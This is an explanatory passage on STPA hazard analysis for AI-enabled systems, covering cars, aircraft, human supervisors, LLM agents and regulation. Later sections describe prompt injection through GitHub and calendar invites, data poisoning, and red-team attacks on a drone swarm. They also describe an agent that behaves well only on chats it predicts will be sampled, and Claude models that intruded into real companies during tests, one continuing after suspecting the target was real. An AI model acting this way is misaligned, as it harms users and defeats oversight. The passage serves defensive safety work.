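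Retraining can replace the whole process model at once. To account for this, analysts can add the developers to the control structure and treat "release a new network" as a command with its own unsafe control actions. One such action is releasing a better network before anyone has adjusted the brake program's cut-off to the new network's scores. Thomas and colleagues work through the opposite command, returning an online service to an earlier software version. This is unsafe if, for example, the earlier version has a security flaw. Stopping the rollback halfway is also unsafe because it leaves some users on the faulty version.

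### Published analyses of driving and flight

In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extend STPA to cover a system's development as well as its operation. They analyse a Level 3 highway driving function, where the car drives itself under set conditions and a person takes over when asked. A jointly trained model turns data from cameras and other sensors into steering, acceleration and braking. They list four losses, including traffic violations and loss of user trust, and six hazards. Their control structure covers five stages, from designing the training scenes to running the finished model on the road.

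They also analyze the model's internal structure, treating perception, navigation, and prediction and planning as separate modules that can send each other bad information. This is possible because the model has explicit interfaces between these modules. In a single undivided network, the analyst would have no such interfaces to diagram.

The paper lists only representative UCAs, so it gives no total. A total would be hard to interpret because a team can raise it by splitting one context into three. The paper discusses eight UCAs from the stages before verification, including incomplete scene design that biases the training data. Kou and colleagues used their results to design monitors for the car while it drives, with graded responses when something goes wrong. They say that a conventional STPA, limited to the car in operation, would have missed most of these UCAs. That is plausible, but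 it follows largely from where they drew the boundary, and the handbook doesn't prohibit analysts from including the developers.

The paper's hazard list also shows how easy it is to make the mistakes from the first step. One hazard is that the car "executes an unreasonable driving trajectory", which leaves open what counts as unreasonable. Another concerns traffic signals, an odd priority for a highway function, though the paper calls the function "urban" at one point.

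The opposite approach is to treat the network as a black box. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes an STPA carried out before the US Air Force let neural networks fly a large uncrewed aircraft in July 2023. The team assumed that the networks "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safeguards around them could cope. The work took three sessions totalling 11 days, including training.

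The team found that the limiters capped each of the networks' commands separately, so they did not block dangerous combinations, or a series of commands that made the aircraft swing more and more widely. Another safeguard switched the networks off at set speed and height limits, but testers couldn't easily change those limits, so they could test the safeguard only by flying the aircraft up to the real limits. The remote pilot also had no direct sign of whether a network was flying the aircraft, because "autonomy mode" could be on when no network was.

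Bowers and Thomas recommended a fix for each problem, but the aircraft's design was already settled, so the team had to handle some of the problems through test procedures. Bowers and Thomas therefore advise doing STPA during design. Their slides don't include a count of UCAs. Of the published analyses covered here, this one gives the clearest evidence that STPA can be useful without knowledge of the network's internals, because all three findings concern the ordinary engineering around the network.

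In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) used a functional hazard assessment rather than STPA to analyse a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle. A flight management system combines the three estimates and instructs the autopilot. The assessment covers the effects of each function stopping or giving wrong results without anyone noticing, so it contains no unsafe control actions (UCAs). It lists six failure conditions, ranging from loss of steering to a network receiving images unlike its training data. The researchers state that the list is not exhaustive.

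The assessment led to new requirements. The training data must include altered images that cover all known variations the network could reasonably encounter, apart from deliberate attacks. The flight management system must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

An STPA team would probably question that last requirement, because it deals only with disagreement and the three networks could agree on a wrong answer. This could happen at night, when darkness affects all three cameras at once. The network chosen for the study had a mean squared error of 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 on morning, afternoon and cloudy images. The team would also ask who receives the announcement. The study considers versions with and without a human supervisor. Without one, some other controller has to receive the warning and be able to act on it while the aircraft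 is still moving down the runway.

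## Analysing the people who supervise an AI system

When a network isn't reliable enough to act alone, designers often have a person supervise it, such as a driver who watches the road, a radiologist who confirms a reading or a clerk who approves a payment. The safety documents then list "a human checks it" as a safeguard, often without analysing it. STPA treats the person as a controller who needs the same analysis as any other. A driver, for example, can see the road clearly and still not know what the brake program is about to do.

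The checker can also take unsafe control actions. A checker who can "approve" or "reject" might approve a wrong output, reject a right one, or decide after the output has taken effect. An analyst who draws only a single box labelled "human oversight" will miss all of these.

### How supervision goes wrong

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have names for the common problems. Each involves a missing or faulty part of the control loop.

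| Problem | What happens | Part of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The person relies too much on the automation and discounts evidence against it | Model of the automation, which overrates its reliability |
| Mode confusion | The person thinks the automation is in one mode when it is in another | Model of the automation's state, or feedback about mode changes |
| Loss of skill | The person gets worse at a task that the automation now does | Means of action, because the person can no longer do the task well |
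| Alarm fatigue | After many false alarms, the person stops responding | Feedback, which arrives but is usually wrong |
| Late takeover | The person takes control too late to prevent the harm | Timing of the feedback or the decision |

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the automation did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, so a figure from one workplace may not hold in another.

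Leveson and Thomas use the loss of Air France 447 to show how modes can change in flight. Ice blocked a pressure probe, and the autopilot lost its airspeed reading and disconnected. The flight controls kept working but switched to a mode without stall protection. A pilot who doesn't notice that switch will rely on protection that is no longer there.

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. On China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot compensated for a malfunctioning engine until it reached its limits, and the pilots received no warning. When they noticed a slight turn and switched off the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft dived.

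### France's questions about human controllers

Ordinary STPA gives analysts little help in explaining why a person would do something unsafe. France, in *Engineering for humans*, her 2017 master's thesis at MIT, extended the method to fill this gap. Her aim was to understand why an unsafe action may look appropriate to the person at the time. Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, condense her guidance into three questions:

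1. **How did the person choose the action?** Analysts consider conflicting goals, the alternatives available, time pressure and fatigue. They also ask whether the person acted from habit, applied a rule or reasoned the problem out.
2. **What did the person believe about the system?** This covers its state and mode, how it would behave next, and the surroundings.
3. **Where did those beliefs come from?** Analysts look at which signals stand out, which ones the person expects, and how much effort it takes to get the rest.

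*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) applies the approach to a General Motors parking system. In one unsafe control action, the driver does not brake when the computer fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may not have seen the obstacle, but the team also considered a driver who knows the system is on, it hasn't reacted and something is in the way. This driver may not realise that the brake pedal still works during automated parking, may try to switch the system off instead of braking, or may still be waiting for it to act.

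One team compared four designs for automating some of a driver's work. In the simplest, the computer only steers. The second adds braking, the third adds gear changes and acceleration, and the fourth adds watching for obstacles. From the simplest design to the fullest, the team counted 5, 13, 28 and 28 unsafe control actions for the computer, and 42, 41, 38 and 44 for the driver. The driver's count was therefore highest in the most automated design, and 12 of those 44 actions were absent from the third design. Because the same team counted all four designs, the comparison is more informative than a single total would be.

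### A driver supervising partial automation

Suppose the pedestrian-braking car is upgraded to steer and hold its speed as well, but the driver must keep watching. An unsafe control action for the driver is "the driver does not brake when a person is in the car's path and the program has not commanded braking". An analyst can use France's questions to identify several scenarios that could lead to this.

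| Question | Scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about state | The system switched itself off on a bend, and the driver didn't notice | A driver who is looking at the road must be able to notice a switch-off |
| Belief about behaviour | The car has braked for every pedestrian so far, so the driver expects it to brake for a man bending down | The driver must be able to tell whether the network has marked the person |
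| Belief about surroundings | The driver sees a woman at the kerb and assumes she will wait | The car must slow down near people who might step out |
| Source of beliefs | A green light shows that the program is running, and the driver takes it to mean that the network can see | The light must not be green when the camera's view is blocked |
| Choice of action | The driver knows the car hasn't braked yet, but it often brakes late, so the driver waits | The program must start braking early enough for the driver to notice if it doesn't |

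A driver who waits to see whether the program brakes is the hardest to help. At 50 km/h, the program has to command full braking 1.4 s before the car would reach the person, so a driver who waits for that moment has less than 1.4 s left. If the driver needs one second to realise that nothing is happening and press the pedal, less than 0.4 s remains. The brakes take 0.5 s to respond, so the car hits the person at the full 50 km/h. To stop in time, this driver would have to start reacting 2.4 s before impact, when the person is 33 m away and the program is not yet late. Drivers therefore can't supervise this braking by waiting for it to fail. They have to drive as if the program weren't there, which is hard to do when the car usually brakes by itself.

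Engineers can test such scenarios on people. *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions* applies a method to a prototype automated vehicle with a safety driver. In one example, the driver brakes too late for a roundabout, perhaps believing that the automation is on and will slow the vehicle, and that the roundabout is still far away. A status display that updates late could cause such a false belief, so the testers delay the display and watch whether the driver forms it.

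Without tests or interviews, the answers to France's questions are guesses. Phillips and colleagues used her questions to study why truck drivers in a Dutch port ignore diversions and head for closed terminals. They found 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios, and designed 29 measures to address them. But their evidence came from documents and interviews with two representatives of the port's management. They had not yet interviewed the people who make the decisions in the port.

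They also criticise the model behind the questions. An answer to one question tends to answer the other two, and people don't choose actions by running an algorithm on their inputs, as France herself noted. For example, a truck driver may go to the closed terminal just to see whether it is closed. This is a fair objection to the model as psychology, though the questions can still prompt useful scenarios. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, warns that engineers often think they can spot flaws in how people and machines interact because they are people themselves. Leveson and Thomas recommend bringing in a human factors expert.

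### Why most alarms can be false

Imagine a hospital system that warns nurses when a patient is becoming seriously ill. It detects 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent for 90% of the others (its specificity). Both figures sound respectable. If 2% of patients are ill, then among 1,000 patients:

- 20 are ill, and the system raises an alarm for 16 of them
- 980 are not ill, and it raises an alarm for 98 of them
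- 16 of the 114 alarms are true, or about 14%

A nurse who answers every alarm finds nothing wrong about six times out of seven. Ignoring some alarms is therefore a reasonable response, but it reduces the protection the system gives. If nurses answer half the alarms, chosen roughly at random, the system and the nurses together catch 8 of the 20 ill patients, although the system's sensitivity is still 80%.

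Nurses who distrust the system's alarms can still trust it too much when it gives no alarm. It gives none for 886 patients, and 882 of them are well. Nurses learn that a patient without an alarm is almost always well, so they have less reason to look closely at the four patients the system missed.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast images, after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8%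 for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Experience helped, but the best group still got more than half of those cases wrong. The experiment gives strong evidence that a suggestion can override expert judgement. It can't show how often this happens in a clinic, because the AI was simulated and readers might well stop trusting a real product that was wrong in three cases out of ten.

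Later studies used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial which suggests that training is a weak defence against automation bias. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice in which the researchers had planted serious errors. About 70% of the physicians chose to look at the advice, and the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial did not compare trained physicians with untrained ones, so the course may still have helped.

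*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one citation supported the model, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

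These are small numbers, and the researchers did not randomly assign which wrong answers came with convincing citations, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. The finding is still a concern for designers, who add citations so that people can check the model, because checking often misled these physicians.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. The 7% isn't comparable with the mammography figures, which appear less reassuring, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. Correct advice overturned a wrong judgement in only 29 assessments, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

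### Design choices and their costs

Reducing the number of alarms also makes the system miss more cases. Suppose the hospital raises its alarm threshold, so that sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 97%. For every 1,000 patients, the system now raises about 41 alarms, of which 12 are true, and misses eight ill patients instead of four. If nurses answered 60% of the old alarms and answer 90% of the new ones, they reach about 11 ill patients instead of 10. If they answered 70% of the old ones, they reach about 11 either way. The hospital has to measure how often staff respond before it can choose a threshold, and the developer's accuracy figures don't include response rates.

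Giving the driver more time to act usually means making the car drive slower. If the driver first notices a person 22 m ahead, they have about 0.2 s to react at 50 km/h before it is too late to stop, and about 1.6 s at 30 km/h. The slower car is much easier to supervise, but its owner may get impatient and switch the system off.

Designers can also make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It takes longer, because the person has to do the whole task first, and it does not always prevent over-reliance. The physicians who gave up 15 of 23 correct answers in the study by Chanda and colleagues had all committed to an answer first.

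Feedback on the system's limits seems useful. For the car, it could be a symbol that disappears when the camera can't see, though the driver would then have to watch a display as well as the road. Explanations of individual decisions have a weaker record. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A citation to a named page of a guideline might meet that condition if the reader opens the page. A heat map over an X-ray probably doesn't, because judging it takes much the same skill as reading the X-ray.

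Some control loops are too fast for a person to supervise, and designers should then remove the person from them. In the last 1.4 s before a collision, the brake program has to be safe enough without the driver, perhaps with a radar to confirm what the camera detects, or with a lower top speed. The manufacturer can then no longer cite the driver as a safeguard and has to show that the rest of the system is good enough. The driver also loses the chance to recognise something the network never learned, such as a man hidden behind a sheet of plywood. The driver can still make slower decisions, such as whether to use the system at all in fog.

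## Language-model applications and agents, and attacks on them

A language model can write an answer, a program or a command to other software. The hazards depend heavily on whether a person checks the text before it has an effect. OpenAI's Codex, a model trained to write code, made suggestions that a programmer could accept or reject. An agent carries out its own choices through software tools, and the person who gave it the task may see only the result.

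### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, included a short hazard analysis that cited Leveson. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues expanded it into a framework in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022).

Engineers usually know what a product can do before they look for its hazards. Nobody knew what Codex could do, so the team first measured its abilities. Codex could handle relationships between two or three variables but struggled with four or more, and it never correctly coordinated processes running at the same time in the team's tests.

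The team then defined four losses: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discriminatory harm, and errors of judgement that hurt people. They rated each hazard from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) for severity and from A (frequent) to E (improbable) for likelihood. For example, they rated Codex's tendency to continue buggy code with more bugs as 2B, which meant "stop operations and rectify immediately". They expected security tools, targeted training and documentation to reduce the rating to 2C, which senior managers could choose to accept.

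The Codex hazard analysis gave a rating of 1E to the hazard that Codex might help someone build a weapons system. The team considered this improbable because Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. That reason won't hold for a better model, so the team asked for continuous evaluation. Limits on how much code a user could generate changed the rating from 1E to 3E, which lowers the severity but not the likelihood. This is odd, because such limits might make a weapon harder to build but wouldn't make it less deadly.

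Most of these hazards could arise only if a programmer accepted the code. The team worried about programmers trusting Codex too much, which it called "falling asleep at the wheel".

### An assistant that looks things up

Many companies and agencies connect a language model to their own documents. The software searches the documents for passages that match a question, and the model writes an answer from those passages. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) applies STPA to such an assistant for military planners, whose orders can run to more than 100 pages. It defines the loss as a planning decision based on wrong information and lists 17 unsafe control actions.

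Suppose a planner asks which unit is guarding a bridge. The search returns last week's order because its wording is closest to the question, and the model reports it accurately, but the unit left yesterday under a newer order. The answer would score perfectly on faithfulness, a common test of whether an answer follows from the retrieved passages. Comparing it with an expert's answer would reveal the error if the expert had read the newer order.

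Schulker compared his list with the measures that researchers used for language models. Some of those measures were unrelated to the losses. Others were missing, and he found nothing in the literature for measuring security problems such as the model revealing information it should keep private. That was in January 2024, so that gap may have narrowed, but the comparison is a good use of STPA because a team can use it to find which tests it lacks.

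His list is less convincing as a set of unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas require each unsafe control action to specify when it would be dangerous, but "LLM provides response too late" doesn't. Several entries describe a component's output, such as a wrong numerical representation of the question, so these are closer to an FMEA.

In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) used STPA on a similar assistant for a fictional team of intelligence analysts. Both work at MITRE, a non-profit that supports US government agencies. They reduced their list of hazards to six scenarios because long lists can overwhelm the people who set priorities. Their tests include red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave.

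| Scenario | Technical risk | Effect on the mission | Ways to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user obtains harmful content | High | Moderate | Red teaming, benchmarks |
| A user does something unauthorised | Low | Moderate | Red teaming |
| An innocent question gets unacceptable content | Low | Low | Red teaming, benchmarks |
| A poor answer goes unnoticed | High | High | User tests, measures of answers and retrieval, benchmarks |
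| A user can't correct a poor answer | Low | High | User tests |
| A user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | User tests |

The ratings apply only to the fictional case. The last column is more widely useful because the only tests for two of the scenarios involve users, so a developer who has only a model's benchmark scores has no evidence about either scenario.

### What tools and autonomy add

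In an agent, a language model chooses a tool, other software runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. In STPA, the model is a controller, its tool calls are commands and the results are feedback.

Two commands that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Planted instructions led an agent to read a user's private files and then publish their contents in a public proposal for a code change. Coding agents have good reasons to read private files and to publish proposals, so a team that examined each tool separately could have approved both.

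Checking every sequence of tool calls soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 tools can make 400 different sequences of two calls and 8,000 of three, even without counting differences in the data each call carries. An STPA team starts from the losses it wants to prevent, such as a leak of private data, so it can search for the sequences that would cause them and ignore most of the rest, though it can still overlook a dangerous one.

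### The calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues use the example of a small agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. The user books an "STD treatment appointment" at noon, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm and the user agrees. The agent then discloses the appointment in its email notifying the user's colleagues.

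Every tool worked and nobody attacked the agent. The user approved the new time, but not the wording of the email.

The researchers adapt the early steps of STPA as follows:

1. **Stakeholders.** The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at the meeting are indirect ones.
2. **Values.** The user values privacy. The others value hearing about changes in good time.
3. **Losses.** Inverting those values gives a leak of private information and late news of a change.
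4. **Behaviours.** The team looks for behaviour that could cause a loss, such as putting private details in an email.
5. **Requirements.** The team decides which losses are important enough to address and writes requirements for them.

This produces two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential details of the event and must omit private information, such as the reason for a change, unless the user authorises sharing it. The agent must also promptly notify everyone else attending whenever it updates an event.

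A language model might interpret "private" differently from one day to the next. Doshi and colleagues therefore turn each requirement into a specification that ordinary software can check:

- **Information flow:** An event's details are private to everyone who isn't attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient, though users can confirm how private something is.
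- **Order:** One email to every attendee must directly follow each call to the update tool.

The information-flow rule avoids the difficult judgement of what is sensitive. A filter that screens outgoing emails has to recognise that "STD treatment" is sensitive, but the rule stops Bob from seeing the title of any appointment he isn't attending, even a fishing trip.

But the rule may block too much if taken literally. The agent chose 3 pm because of the appointment, so the new time is arguably derived from private information. The rule would then forbid the email that the second rule requires. The researchers allow for steps that release data, such as user confirmation, but developers still have to decide how far to trace the influence of a private fact.

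Separate software would intercept each tool call before it runs, so that nothing depends on the model obeying the rules. It has four possible responses:

| Tier | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses the action | Private event details are about to go into an email |
| Require | Makes sure that an action happens | One email goes to each attendee after an update |
| Allow | Lets the action proceed without asking | The agent sends each attendee a first notification |
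| Confirm | Asks the user | The email would include private information |

The last tier, human approval, is only for doubtful or serious cases, because people who have to approve everything soon approve without reading, much as nurses stop responding to alarms that are usually false.

All four tiers rely on labels showing whether data is confidential, what a tool can do and whether its output is trustworthy. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, makes these labels optional. Doshi and colleagues want to make them compulsory. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but a tool from an unknown supplier might label a private field as public. The enforcing software would then have a wrong process model and would allow the leak.

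Their procedure omits the control structure and the four categories of unsafe control action, which would have exposed more problems. If the calendar rejects an update, the order rule still requires an email after the call, so the agent tells Bob about a move that never happened. Neither example rule stops the agent from moving a board meeting to make room for a haircut, as long as it notifies the board, even though the researchers mention wrongly moved high-priority meetings as a risk.

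### What the formal check showed

Doshi and colleagues tested their design in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Alloy includes a program that searches for cases in which a stated property fails. They described the agent's steps, tools, messages and labels, and defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. The program then tried every sequence of steps up to a fixed size.

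Without the rules, it quickly found leaks, such as private data in an email to an outsider. With the rules, it found no leaks, but it did find sequences in which the agent still did its job by creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants. The second result matters because rules that blocked every action would also prevent leaks.

The paper concludes that violations "cannot occur with the given tools", which is more than a bounded search can establish. A search limited to ten steps could miss a leak that takes eleven. Engineers often accept this limitation because many design errors show up in small examples.

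The check also covered only a description of the design, not a deployed agent, and the software that would intercept tool calls was still a plan. The result shows that the rules work together in the model if every label is correct and every call goes through the checkpoint. It does not measure how often the rules would block a real agent from useful work.

They restrict the method to agents with a narrow task, because nobody can write precise requirements for an assistant that might do anything. A coding agent that can run any command would be much harder to constrain, because that one tool can do what would otherwise take hundreds of tools. They also accept that some high-stakes jobs should not be given to an agent.

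### Prompts for finding causes of loss of control

*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts for the last step of STPA. Each prompt links a part of the control loop to a characteristic of AI that could make that part go wrong. The paper uses "loss of control" in the STAMP sense, which covers any failure to keep a system within its safety constraints, so a single missed warning could count. Much writing on AI safety uses the phrase more narrowly, for an AI system operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

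They try the prompts on an invented case. An intelligence agency uses an agent to read suspects' chats and flag plans for bombings, while human controllers check samples of its work and adjust it. The prompts lead to scenarios like these:

- **The controllers' decisions:** They depend on the agent so much that they keep using it after it makes errors.
- **Their model of the agent:** They add a keyword to its instructions and don't realise that this changes how it judges other conversations.
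- **Their commands:** An update waits weeks for approval, and the plotters change their code words in the meantime.
- **Their feedback:** The agent can predict which chats they will sample, and follows instructions only on those.

The feedback scenario implies that the agent must have no access to information about the sampling. The agency can enforce this constraint without knowing whether the agent would ever deceive anyone.

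Listing only one loss at the start, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, also narrowed the analysis in this case. People whom the agent wrongly flags appear only briefly, in one row of a table, although a false accusation of terrorism is a serious harm.

Barrett and colleagues limit the prompts to human controllers who oversee a system containing an AI while it is in use. They leave out groups of interacting agents, systems that modify themselves, and controllers who rely on AI for their own decisions. They found the prompts easy to apply, but they had written the prompts themselves and didn't compare them with another method. It is still unknown whether other teams would find more hazards with the table than without it.

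*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) says that STPA has recently been applied to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

### Attackers as causes of unsafe control actions

STPA-Sec is a version of STPA for security. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) explain that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent. STPA-Sec can therefore use the same losses, hazards and unsafe control actions as STPA. In the last step, the team also asks how someone could deliberately cause each unsafe control action.

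A related method, STPA-SafeSec, treats safety and security in one analysis. It adds a diagram of the hardware and networks beneath the control structure, so the team can see which components an attacker would have to reach. Ordinary STPA leaves out these physical details on purpose, but they matter for security because a radio link and a sealed cable offer an attacker very different opportunities.

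In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Suppose a stranger sends the calendar agent's user an invitation whose description tells the agent to email the stranger the rest of the week's events. The agent reads the description when it lists the calendar. As in the accident with Bob, the unsafe control action is that the agent sends private details to someone who shouldn't have them. The cause is different, because a feedback path now carries a command from a person who has no authority over the agent.

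The information-flow rule would block this email, since the stranger isn't attending those events. A rule written to prevent an accident also stops an attack here. However, the stranger could tell the agent to cancel the week's meetings instead. The agent would notify everyone, as the second rule requires, and break neither rule. Preventing this requires another constraint, such as asking the user to confirm any change requested in an untrusted message.

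Attackers can also poison a model's training data. For the pedestrian-braking car, someone might add pictures that teach the network to ignore people carrying a particular sign. The program would then fail to brake for them, which is UCA-1 again. If the training set merely lacked such people, the developers could collect more pictures. With an attacker involved, they also have to control who can add pictures and check where existing ones came from.

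Small error rates give less protection against an attacker, who can keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of injected instructions and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Doshi and colleagues prefer fixed rules to such filters for this reason. A safety team's own software also needs protection. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a language-model tool for hazard analysis and found that a tampered system description could steer the tool.

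### Wargaming a drone swarm

Defenders who analyse their own system may overlook what an outsider would try. Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute therefore combined STPA-Sec with a wargame. In their scenario, one person supervises a swarm of drones guarding the edge of a military base. A language-model agent turns that person's wishes into mission commands, and a vision model detects intruders. The blue team used STPA-Sec to choose defences. The red team knew little about the design, so it worked out what any such system would have to do and looked for ways to disrupt those functions.

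The teams identified the same four losses, but the blue team put death and injury first, while the red team put loss of sensitive information first. Their hazards mostly matched too, but the blue team missed one that the red team listed, a drone becoming uncontrollable. This is a large omission from the first step, on which the rest of the blue team's analysis depended.

Three attacks targeted the same unsafe control action, in which a drone raises no alert about an unidentified person:

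| Red's plan | Blue's defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise intruders as friendly troops | Markers that identify friendly troops | Failed |
| Wear patterns designed to confuse the vision model | Training and image processing, both under consideration | Needs a practical test |
| Create ambiguous signs that draw the drone away | None | Succeeded |

In the successful attack, the drone investigated something unclear, as its designers wanted. A team that tested only the vision model would not have found this weakness. Walsh and colleagues cite earlier research at their institute, which found that red teams often attack the model and neglect the surrounding system and the real harm.

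Red proposed 21 attacks in total. Blue had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 succeeded at least partly. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, but the exercise had no comparison blue team working without STPA-Sec. Both teams also used system theory, so they may share blind spots. The exercise is better evidence that wargaming is useful, because the wargame exposed the gaps in blue's analysis.

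### When safety and security conflict

One of red's attacks was to trigger the drones' fail-safes by making sensors fail. Suppose a drone lands when it loses an important sensor. Landing satisfies a safety constraint, because a drone that can't sense its surroundings might hit someone and must not keep flying near people. But it also lets an intruder who can disable the sensor ground the drone, which breaks the security constraint that an outsider must not be able to stop the surveillance.

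In a joint analysis, the team considers both constraints before fixing either requirement. The drone could still land, but only after the system has sent a replacement and alerted the operator. This requires buying spare drones, and the red team had a plan to draw away two at once. The car has a similar problem. Stopping when the camera is blinded protects pedestrians, but it would let anyone with a bright lamp stop the car in front of a lorry.

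### Evaluations connected to the internet

A wrong process model can also turn a security test into a real intrusion. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). The models had to find hidden information in a simulated network. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected.

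*Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that ran the exercises, knew about the error. The people had therefore passed their own mistaken belief on to the models. Feedback was also slow. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Two of the three companies hadn't noticed anything.

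Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations*, in Financial Express, quotes the company as saying that in most cases they acted "while holding a false belief about whether the environment was real". But Help Net Security reports that one model carried on after concluding that its target was probably real. Another stopped when it recognised a real system, according to Financial Express. The instructions had set no limits on where to look, so even a model that knew its target was real had no stated rule against continuing.

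An STPA team would derive constraints for both problems. The model must stop when there is evidence that a target is real. The test network must block outside connections regardless of what is in the instructions, and someone must check this before each run. The network constraint is more dependable because it still works when both the model and the people running the test are wrong.

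## Companies and regulators as parts of the control structure

If a test network must be checked before every run, someone has to order the check and find out when it is skipped. Inside a company, this may be a safety manager. If the manager neglects this duty, only someone further up, such as an auditor or a regulator, can notice. Analysts using STPA can therefore extend the control structure diagram from the product up to the legislature and look for gaps in the same way at every level.

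### Extending the diagram above the product

For the pedestrian-braking car, the level above the manufacturer might be a road safety agency that can order a recall. One unsafe control action is "the agency does not order a recall when the latest network misses people in wheelchairs". The analyst then asks why the agency might fail to act. Perhaps crash reports don't record which version of the network a car was running, so the agency sees a few scattered accidents and doesn't realise that one update caused them all. The analyst therefore adds the constraint that the manufacturer must report the version with every crash, which someone studying only the car would have no reason to write.

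A frontier AI developer has more levels. In California, the structure looks roughly like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws | Annual report on incidents |
| State emergency office | Instructions for reporting, but no permits | Incident reports, summaries of the company's risk assessments |
| Company leadership | Decisions on training and release, safety policies | Risk reports, audits, warnings from staff |
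| Safety team | Limits on what the model can access, orders to stop it | Monitoring alerts |
| Engineers | Tasks, approval of the model's work | The model's code and explanations |

The top two rows come from the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires advanced AI developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, sets up incident reporting, and extends whistleblower protections. None of these measures requires a company to get approval from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) before using a model, whereas an aviation regulator can refuse to certify an aircraft.

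The feedback is also limited. Cal OES uses its web page for confidential reports, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, to collect reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The company writes both, so the office relies on the company's own account.

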